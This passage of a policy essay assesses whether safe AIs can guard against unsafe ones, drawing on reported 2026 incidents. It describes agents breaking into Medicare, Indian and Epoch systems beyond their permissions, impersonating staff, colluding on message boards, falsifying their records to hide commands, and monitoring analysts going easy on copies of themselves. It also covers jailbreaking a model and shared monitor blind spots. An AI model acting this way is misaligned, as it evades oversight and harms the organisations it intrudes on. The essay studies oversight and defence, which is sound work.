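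The incident is weaker evidence about AIs whose job is to monitor others. None of these agents had that job, and most were under pressure to finish an impossible task. A bank's monitoring AI would have clear instructions, someone to report to and no such task to finish.

### AIs that have the job of watching

OpenAI offers customers a feature in which a separate model reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out, and blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the attackers' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging, but the experiments were preliminary, and the attack was already over, so no agent had a chance to adapt to the reviewer.

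The investigation was itself a test of AI oversight, with less favourable results. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read 1,300 records that often ran to millions of words, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing. Without the agents, they couldn't have completed an investigation of that size in the time. But the agents made mistakes that the investigators think a competent human would have avoided. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records.

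The analysts were also too sympathetic to the attackers. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst who reported this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst was lying, but they couldn't rule it out, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and was now judging copies of itself.

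A monitor also depends on accurate records. The attackers developed ways to make a record show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the agents' records contain successful tests of this. Wijk and colleagues say the tests altered the records that they themselves were reading, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. Neither report explains the difference. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious, but an early search for deception had missed them completely. Even an honest monitor could therefore give a false assurance of safety if it relied only on an agent's records.

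### Blind spots that monitors share

Monitors can fail together without colluding. Suppose a bank uses three AIs to check for attacks, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks are of a kind that none of the three can recognise, and that each misses 10 per cent of the rest independently. Together they miss

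0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1 per cent,

which is about fifty times as many. Adding monitors hardly helps after that.

| Number of monitors | Missed with no shared blind spot | Missed with a 1% shared blind spot | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

These figures are also optimistic because they hold only if attackers don't know where the blind spot is. An attacker who discovers it can use it every time, and the monitors will then miss every attack, however many monitors there are.

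Banks and their regulators have long faced a similar problem. Other banks can absorb the loss when one bank makes a bad loan, but not when they have all made the same one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build many products. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

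Their central mathematical result is that part of the risk from a shared model remains however many agents there are. In an invented example, each of 100 banks has an AI with a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously this year. If the failures are independent, most of the banks will almost certainly be fine. If they all depend on the same flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 AIs fail at once. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so average losses would not reveal the difference. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar limit on detection, which more monitoring can't remove.

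They also model agents that respond to each other. If agents defer to their peers, one agent's bad decision makes the next more likely, and harm multiplies through the group. If agents defer more under stress, they can fail together even without a common shock from outside. A compromised agent may also persuade others to misbehave, so separating their computer systems isn't enough if they can still communicate. The model fits the agent in the Hugging Face attack that carried on because its peers were doing the same, though it wasn't built to explain that attack.

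Nagaraj and Lee separate harm that people can undo from harm they can't. A monitor that is late or only fairly reliable still helps with reversible harm. For example, a bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer an hour later may still recover the money. For irreversible harm, they conclude that no amount of monitoring while the agents are running changes the long-run chance of catastrophe, and that only prevention in advance does, either by removing an agent's ability to cause the harm or by limiting how many agents depend on one model.

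That conclusion assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, but sometimes it can. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, but a DNA supplier's AI can hold a suspicious order for a week while people investigate. The conclusion therefore applies to harm that no monitor recognises or can respond to in time. The paper also uses illustrative numbers and leaves open how to measure the real ones. Still, it establishes that a majority of safe AIs built on one model would offer much less protection against an irreversible disaster than one would expect from their number.

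### Making oversight more reliable

One remedy is to use monitors of different designs, from different companies, which could shrink the blind spot they share. In the table, shrinking the shared blind spot of three monitors from 5 to 1 per cent of attacks reduces the share of attacks they miss from 5.1 to 1.1 per cent. Keeping the larger blind spot and adding two more monitors reduces the 5.1 per cent by only a tenth of a percentage point.

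But models from different companies may be more alike than they look, since the companies use similar training methods and much of the same text. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Differences between models also don't always stop them from cooperating. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys and code that the earlier attackers had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. Both models came from OpenAI, so this is weak evidence about models from different companies, but it shows that AIs can use the results of each other's misconduct without running at the same time. Buyers who want independent monitors would have to test whether the monitors miss the same attacks.

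People could also give AIs better reasons to report. The Hugging Face attackers' reasons for staying silent were partly practical, and they suggest simple improvements. Developers could tell agents that reporting is part of every task, provide a channel that always works, make clear that no group of agents can authorise wrongdoing, and reward reports during training. OpenAI's finding about its product instructions is some evidence that such measures would change behaviour. The measures should work best on AIs that are basically safe but have picked up bad habits. An AI that is waiting for a chance at a large prize would be harder to persuade.

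Rewarding AIs for reporting one another also leads to false accusations. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, 100 of which involve serious wrongdoing. If other AIs report 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly report 1 per cent of the rest, people receive 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. Staff will ignore most reports if fewer than one in a hundred is right, much as OpenAI's staff decided to let a run continue despite a single alert that turned out to matter. An unsafe AI could deliberately make the problem worse by accusing safe ones. Reports become useful when several independent AIs report the same agent, which again requires monitors that don't make the same mistakes.

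A different approach is to use monitors without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. It would form possible explanations of what it observes, judge how likely each one is and answer questions about them. A company could ask it how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. Since the Scientist AI would have no goals, other AIs would have nothing to offer it. This addresses the risk that a monitor clever enough to understand unsafe AIs might betray people, as long as intelligence and goals can be separated.

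The monitor would still need accurate information, which the agents it was assessing might falsify. If everyone relied on the same monitor, its mistakes about the world would affect them all, so there would have to be several, built in different ways. A monitor could only estimate the danger of an action, so somebody would have to decide how much risk to allow and accept the delays and lost business when it blocked harmless actions.

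Monitors without goals can be useful even if they aren't very intelligent. Security and monitoring software that looked for unusual activity or failures alerted OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The software had no peers to help or test to pass, but it also couldn't explain what the activity meant, and staff took weeks to understand it. With a working Scientist AI, staff could have found out in June that hundreds of agents were learning to conspire, but they would still have had to stop the tests.

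## Whether a head start lets defenders prepare in time

Even if AIs don't reliably report one another, people can prepare for an attack before anyone is able to launch it. For example, a bank that has already repaired its software depends much less on a warning that an AI is about to break in. On this view, safe AIs can protect the world if defenders get each dangerous capability before unsafe AIs do and use this head start to strengthen whatever the capability threatens.

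Defenders can prepare in time if their head start lasts at least as long as preparation takes. If they have six months but need ten, people are vulnerable for four months.

### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

A capability that only a few rich companies have today usually becomes cheap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same process can keep those companies in front. In their model, i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, b is the number of calculations it buys, and p is the performance of the resulting AI, such as its accuracy on a test. Then

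b = fₕ(i) and p = fₐ(b), so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

As chips get cheaper and researchers find training methods that need fewer calculations, a developer can reach the same performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount gets better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the calculations needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those trends would cut the cost of a fixed capability about 3.6-fold each year.

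GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If that cost fell as fast as it has for image recognition, training an equally good model would cost $10 million after nearly two years, $1 million after about three and a half, and $100,000 after about five and a half. These figures are rough, since language models may not follow the same trend.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a company that spends heavily to build the best models, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual with very little. The company gets a new capability first, then the firm, then the individual. By then the company probably has something better. Leading companies have also raised their spending faster than others and become reluctant to publish their methods, and some design their own chips, all of which extends their lead.

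The company could therefore use its newest model to protect people from the individual's older one, for instance by finding software flaws before the older model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

Capabilities can spread much faster than one would expect from falling training costs. When a company publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets the model's capabilities at once, and the company can't take them back. Thieves who copy the parameters don't have to pay for training either. The head start therefore depends heavily on when developers publish and how well they guard their computers. It also depends on their testing, because defenders may have no head start if users discover a dangerous ability only after a model's release.

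### When a lead doesn't help

A lead is less useful when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can barely improve on a poorer one. Attacks could have a similar ceiling. If a bank's software has 50 flaws and both the newest model and last year's can find all of them, the bank gains little from having the newest model. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies could still run many more copies of their models, which would help the bank search faster.

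A ceiling could also help defenders in the long run. Once the bank has repaired all 50 flaws, even a more capable attacker has nothing left to find in that software. The danger is greatest while everyone can find the flaws and many owners haven't repaired them.

A lead may also be useless where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AI models that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. The cure is harder to design because it has to work safely in the human body, while the poison only has to do harm. Specialised biology models can also need little computing power. Training AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so a small laboratory might reach a dangerous capability before a large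 company does.

The leaders' models also have to be safe, because defenders can't rely on models that are hard to control. Pilz and colleagues add that a leading company that puts safety ahead of capability may lose some of its lead. If it decides that a model is too dangerous to use, falling costs will eventually let someone else build a similar one. Alexander's Dr. Good faces this problem even if he starts well ahead of Dr. Amoral, because he isn't using his AI to prepare while he is making it safe.

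### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when the most advanced models gain a capability and when widely available models do. During this time, people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She proposes this as an alternative to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters and building safeguards into models.

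Toner thinks restricting AI can't work indefinitely, because terrorists only need a model capable enough for their attack, not the best one available. An AI that can help a novice attack a power grid remains dangerous after better models appear, and it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

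Toner's alternative is to use a delay to make the capability less harmful by the time it spreads. In cybersecurity, governments could help power and water operators improve their defences, encourage companies to build the best available AI into security products, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests vaccines that work against many viruses, alongside familiar measures such as DNA screening. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches. Many don't involve AI, so they would help even if safe AIs turned out less useful than people hope.

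People can extend the head start at either end. Developers can keep new models private for longer, so everyone else gets them later. Researchers can forecast a capability before any model has it, so defenders can start preparing sooner. A forecast can give a hospital reason to replace old machines and keep backups, even though it won't identify a particular flaw in the hospital's software.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking, in which case keeping new models private would not help. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AIs that try to take control themselves.

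*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that societies should adapt to AI as well as limit what AI systems can do. It treats resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. On this view, the same head start helps a country more if its hospitals, utilities and officials can change quickly.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader approach of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. The defences he has in mind are sturdier physical infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people recognise scams and falsehoods.

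Buterin cares about defence partly because it affects who holds power. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping a country of small self-governing cantons survive. By contrast, spam is so hard to block that a few large companies now run most email, and new services struggle to get started. If AI makes attacks easy and defence hard, people may turn to one powerful protector and then be unable to remove it.

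Buterin (2025) says in *d/acc* that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Such technology would make a safe majority less important. Once installed, an air filter removes a virus from a classroom whether 90 per cent or only 40 per cent of the world's AIs are safe.

Buterin takes seriously the objection that defenders may not have time to prepare. Some of his critics expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. He first proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AIs do. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners of data centres and laboratories a reason to improve their security.

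If that weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. To make such a cut possible, industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies approve each week. The approval would cover all such hardware or none of it, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

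Such a pause would lengthen the head start but also take away most of the computing power that safe AIs need for defence. It would therefore help most with slow physical work, such as installing air filters and replacing old control systems, and least with work that AIs do themselves. It also wouldn't stop someone from running an existing open-weight model on consumer hardware, which Buterin would not restrict.

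In a later essay, *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies his approach to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In their darker ending, the leading AI spreads hidden biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives this AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

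Buterin's rough guess is that better air quality could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, about as many as with measles, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. He accepts that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but hopes that a high chance of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

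Buterin's argument relies on three conditions. At least some of the local police, health services and other bodies that protect people must be outside the attacking AI's control. The AI must be unable to disable all of people's defences at once by hacking them. And it must not have persuaded people that they don't need defences. Buterin would counter such persuasion by giving everyone, or at least officials and programmers, a personal AI that is loyal to them and detects manipulation. An AI far ahead of all others might break all three conditions.

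Pilz and colleagues see the leaders' advantage as a chance to protect everyone else. Buterin wants the leader to have only a limited lead because he worries that the leader itself could become the threat, whether through its AI's own goals or through close ties to an army. If he is right, a longer head start isn't always better. Defenders need long enough to finish their repairs, but a company several years ahead of everyone might be impossible to stop if its AI turned out to be unsafe. Spreading the head start among many defenders would lower that risk, although each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal the model.

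### Whether hardening the world is realistic

Hardening has an advantage over making any single AI safe, because it works wherever the attack comes from. A water plant whose pumps ignore dangerous commands is safer from a badly designed AI, an escaped one, and an obedient one whose owner wants to kill people. It is also safer from human criminals, so the money isn't wasted if dangerous AI never appears.

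Preparing in time is difficult because so many things need protection. Power stations, food supplies, weapons stores, laboratories and self-driving cars could all cause serious harm if an AI controlled them. Disconnecting a machine from the internet helps, but even human attackers have got around that. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network after people carried it in on portable drives.

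An AI could also get past defences by manipulating the people who run them. To guard against this, an operator could require five employees to approve any dangerous action separately. If an AI had a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of them, and these chances were independent, it would persuade all five only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But an argument that fools one employee may well fool colleagues with the same training, and a forged order from their manager could fool them all. Hardening also does little against a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of. It is most promising against AIs that are somewhat more capable than people and have to use existing weapons and infrastructure.

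Governments also need a reason to pay. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer one based on rivalry between states. They warn against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This is meant to deter conflict and avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

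Frelinger and Mueller draw on what stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to rush its own AI or attack its rival's data centres, so it could spend longer on safety. However, a strategy for protecting the United States doesn't necessarily protect other countries, and a rival may not be able to tell whether a new American capability is meant for defence.

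Another RAND paper, from July 2026, argues that if AI incidents become more common and damaging, the ability to manage them could give a company or country a strategic advantage. Without that advantage, each government would prefer that others pay for the world's safety. A country that gets its hospitals running again in a day while its rival takes a month benefits directly from its own spending.

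### How long the head start is

The best available measure of the head start is how far open-weight models are behind the leading private ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put this lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models. A defence that takes two years to prepare therefore won't be ready in time unless work on it starts long before the capability exists.

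A lone individual may have to wait longer than well-funded criminals to run a dangerous model. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters took up only half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But Toner observes that a high-end laptop can often do what once required a world-class computing cluster within just a couple of years. So defenders may have a few months before well-funded criminals can run a dangerous model and a couple of years before almost anyone can. Cloud companies that check their customers could make use of this gap.

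Defenders lose part of the lag if they are slow to adopt new models. If a hospital's software supplier starts using a new model three months after its release, a four-month lag leaves the supplier one month. Early access can lengthen the head start. Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models of 2026. Two months of early access would turn a four-month lag after release into a six-month head start for the organisations that received it, but a small water company without early access would benefit only if those organisations repaired software it also used.

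The lag also overstates the defenders' head start if an attacker doesn't need an open-weight model. A criminal may trick a private model into helping, and a government may steal one. The most capable model may also be unsafe, and then defenders outside the company that built it are behind from the start. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so Hugging Face couldn't have used that model to prepare.

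### Cybersecurity as the live test

Computer security should provide fairly early evidence of whether a head start helps defenders, because AIs can find and repair flaws without waiting for laboratories or factories. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might affect each one. He finds that AI should help defenders in some respects and attackers in others, but describes his assessments as preliminary.

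Defenders can design their own networks, monitor them and add several barriers that an intruder has to pass. Attackers can choose the time and the target, and may need to succeed only once. Defenders also have more bureaucracy and have to keep their systems running. A head start helps with some of these problems more than others. It gives defenders time to redesign a network, but a hospital still can't switch off its patient monitors whenever a supplier releases a software fix.

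Defenders' resources also vary enormously. Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff, yet some carry substantial risks. State, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of America's critical infrastructure, which is complex and hard to defend evenly. Published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how much defence it takes to stop a given amount of attack.

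Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, because if everyone has AIs that find flaws, software companies will run them on each new program and fix the flaws before release. He expects some flaws to remain in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to define, but not in the systems that keep people alive. As evidence, he points to a falling number of flaws per thousand lines of code. An AI research tool compiled those figures, and they assume the best security techniques, so they don't describe the old software in a typical factory. He has better evidence in *My techno-optimism*, where he observes that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency has stayed safe for over a decade, although anyone who broke into the owners' wallets could steal it anonymously.

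Buterin agrees that the short term could be dangerous if only attackers have a superhuman tool for finding flaws. Defenders also have to get from finding a flaw to having everyone install the repair, and a timeline with mostly invented figures shows why this matters. A leading company finishes a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software:

1. After two weeks, the software's maker gets access to the model.
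2. A month later, the maker has found the flaws.
3. After another month, it publishes a repaired version.
4. Users then install the repair at a steady rate, until an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

The first three steps take two and a half months. Epoch's four-month lag then leaves users six weeks to install the repair, and the upper end of the Institute's range leaves them four and a half months. The table assumes that half of the users who still lack the repair install it each month in the faster case, and half every six months in the slower one.

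| Lag | Time left to install the repair | Still vulnerable, faster installation | Still vulnerable, slower installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 35% | 84% |
| 7 months | 4.5 months | 4% | 59% |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 0.1% | 33% |

Phones and web browsers that update themselves can be even quicker than the faster case. Industrial machines and medical devices may be closer to the slower one, because their owners have to test a repair and sometimes stop the machine to install it. If AI cut the first three steps from two and a half months to one month, a four-month lag would leave about 13 per cent of the faster users vulnerable, but 71 per cent of the slower ones. A large number of discovered flaws is therefore poor evidence of safety unless we also know how many machines have received the repair.

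Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, perhaps with a weaker model than the one that first found the flaw. Users who delay installing the repair may then be in danger before the open-weight model is released. Software makers can reduce this risk by installing repairs automatically, although a faulty update could disable many machines at once.

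How much the remaining flaws matter depends on the kind of harm they could allow. If 10,000 hospitals use the software, a seven-month lag leaves about 440 vulnerable even with faster installation. That is far fewer than 3,500, and most patients would be much safer. But if breaking into a single weapons laboratory were enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, protecting 96 per cent of such laboratories might achieve very little. Defenders would need to repair the laboratories' software first and confirm that every laboratory had installed the repair.

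Defenders also have to prepare again each time AI gains a new dangerous capability. If preparation takes six months and attackers get the capability four months after defenders do, people are vulnerable for two months each time. If a new dangerous capability arrives every four months, people are vulnerable half the time. If AI then advances twice as fast, so that the attackers' lag and the interval between capabilities both shrink to two months, but preparation still takes six, people are always vulnerable. At the original pace, a forecast that let defenders start two months earlier would close the gap.

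The evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Joshua Saxe thinks AI has favoured defenders, while Barten and Martin think attackers have a moderate advantage. Both views could be partly right, since AI might help a large company repair thousands of flaws while a small one falls further behind. The Hugging Face incident suggests that having the best models isn't enough, because the agents got in with exposed passwords, and keeping passwords private doesn't require a new model.

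## Finding, identifying and lawfully stopping an unsafe AI

Better software and carefully kept passwords won't stop every attack. After one succeeds, people have to notice the harm, establish that an AI caused it, find out who is responsible for that AI, get authority to act, stop the AI, and confirm that no copies remain. Safe AIs could help with every step, but much of the work depends on people answering emails and on courts and ministries making decisions, all of which happens at a human pace.

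A break-in from 2026 shows how long it can take to discover and report what an unsafe AI has done. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

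The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about 93 days after it happened. Apparently nobody outside OpenAI knew about it for the first 84 days.

### Noticing the harm

The Medicare agent seems to have done little damage, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. The same 84-day delay would matter far more with an AI that was trying to spread. If such an AI doubled its computing power every month, it would have about seven times as much by the end of the delay.

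Other incidents in 2026 also took months to come to light.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare website | 18 June | OpenAI's review, in August | 10 September (the agency) | 84 days |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | Tests from April | Anthropic's review of its tests | 30 July (the public) | Three to four months for the earliest tests |
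| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | The testing company told Google in late July | September (the public) | Three to five months |
| Several developers' agents, Indian organisations | Not published | The developers' own reviews | 15 October (the public) | Unknown |
| Trajectory Labs' agents, Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch noticed; Trajectory Labs read its agents' transcripts | 21 October (Trajectory Labs told Epoch) | About a day |

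The delays aren't strictly comparable, because some are measured to when the victim found out and others to when the public did. Google says that all three companies learned of the Gemini break-ins, and that the model stopped once it recognised it had reached real systems. According to Slovenske novice's *Še en incident*, Google saw no need to tell the public because the break-ins had caused no harm. The table probably also makes discovery look quicker than it is, because it leaves out incidents nobody has found yet.

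Victims rarely noticed the intrusions. None of the Indian organisations had detected the agents reading their business records and personal data, Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found out only because the AI companies volunteered the information. The three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed either, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*.

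Epoch AI was an exception. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* recounts how Trajectory Labs, a research company, told about 40 agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and never to give up. Epoch noticed the agents probing its website and gave them a way to write to its staff. They sent 487 messages in three hours, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. Forty agents behaving like this are hard to miss, but an AI that wanted to avoid notice would act alone and log in with a valid password, which would make it look much like an employee.

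Sometimes a person catches the problem before it does harm. In 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute on the live internet, a human maintainer, who helps decide what goes into a shared piece of software, rejected malicious code. This is the best time to catch such code because it hasn't spread yet, but doing so requires someone to review every change.

The search for past incidents continues. In October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Volunteers are searching too. After Reuters documented thousands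 of agents trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki, they found one site after another where stray agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Safe AIs could shorten these delays considerably. A developer's monitoring AI could read its agents' records while they run, rather than months later. A victim's AI could question each unusual login as it happens. Speed matters because criminals also use agents. CERT-In has seen criminal campaigns in India do damage in hours that used to take days. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a worldwide campaign against print-management software in which an attacker gained control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in.

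An AI could also sort incoming reports. The Australian agency checked its public inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A safe AI could have tested OpenAI's claim within minutes and alerted someone. But it could not have shortened the 84 days before the email arrived, which made up nearly all of the delay.

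### Establishing whose AI did it

Most of the incidents in the table have a known culprit because a developer or testing company had records of what its agents did. Checking such records was the method that worked best in 2026, but they are unlikely to exist for an open-weight model on private machines or a copy that has escaped, which are the AIs people have most reason to fear.

Without such records, investigators have to work out whether an AI was involved, which model it was and who was running it. In September, Spain's data protection authority reported its first breach blamed on an AI agent acting on its own. Its deputy director warned that the account came from the organisation under attack and needed further analysis, as Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports. He added that the use of a particular model doesn't show that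 its provider's systems were compromised, or that anyone designed the model to do harm. Even Epoch, which had exchanged messages with the agents on its website, couldn't independently confirm which model they ran on and had to rely on Trajectory Labs' statement that it was Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Investigators may identify the model without finding the person using it. In November, Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reported on an agent that had broken into a European telecommunications company and 13 affiliated firms. Anna Pham, who runs a non-profit that studies malicious software, came across the agent's server during a routine check. She could tell that the agent used a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, and that it had obeyed every request in over 70 sessions. She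 found that its operator wrote Chinese, but couldn't tell who the operator was. Pham stressed that the agent wasn't rogue, because it had done exactly what its operator wanted.

The language attackers use is weak evidence of who they are, and AI makes it weaker. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) reports Google's claim to have found what is probably the first fully automated cyberattack, against French websites. Google attributes it to Russian-speaking hackers, who used Russian in their technical documents, but anyone with a chatbot can now produce such documents in fluent Russian.

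A wrong identification could be worse than none. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise run at RAND four times in 2025 with different participants. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the officials who advise the American president on national security. About a third of the participants were current or former officials, and the rest were researchers from RAND and elsewhere.

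The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

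The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly, for example to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. An unsafe AI that understood this could plant evidence against China and let the two countries fight each other.

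The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would give investigators more time. But many players thought that if a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the story, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

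The exercise collected recommendations from about fifty people in an invented crisis, so it can't show whether their advice would have worked. It is better evidence that officials would want an answer within days, but in 2026 answers often took months.

Safe AIs could compare traces from hundreds of victims and study captured copies of the attacker. The players wanted the government to be able to do this, though they noted that most of the expertise is in private companies. The findings would also have to convince a rival. Chinese officials might dismiss an American AI's claim that a rogue AI was to blame, but that would be harder if a Chinese AI had examined the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. That would require the two governments to be in contact already, and players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China before any crisis.

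### Who may act, and where

Knowing whose AI caused the harm doesn't give anyone the right to stop that AI. LeCun compared good AIs to police and armies, whose powers have quite different limits. The analysis that introduced the single domain theorem distinguishes five legal forms a defensive AI could take.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Few rights on anyone else's machines |
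| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | Only after an offence, and only in its own territory |
| Army | Act abroad | The law of war; normally no action against its own citizens; risk of escalation |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery could cause a conflict |
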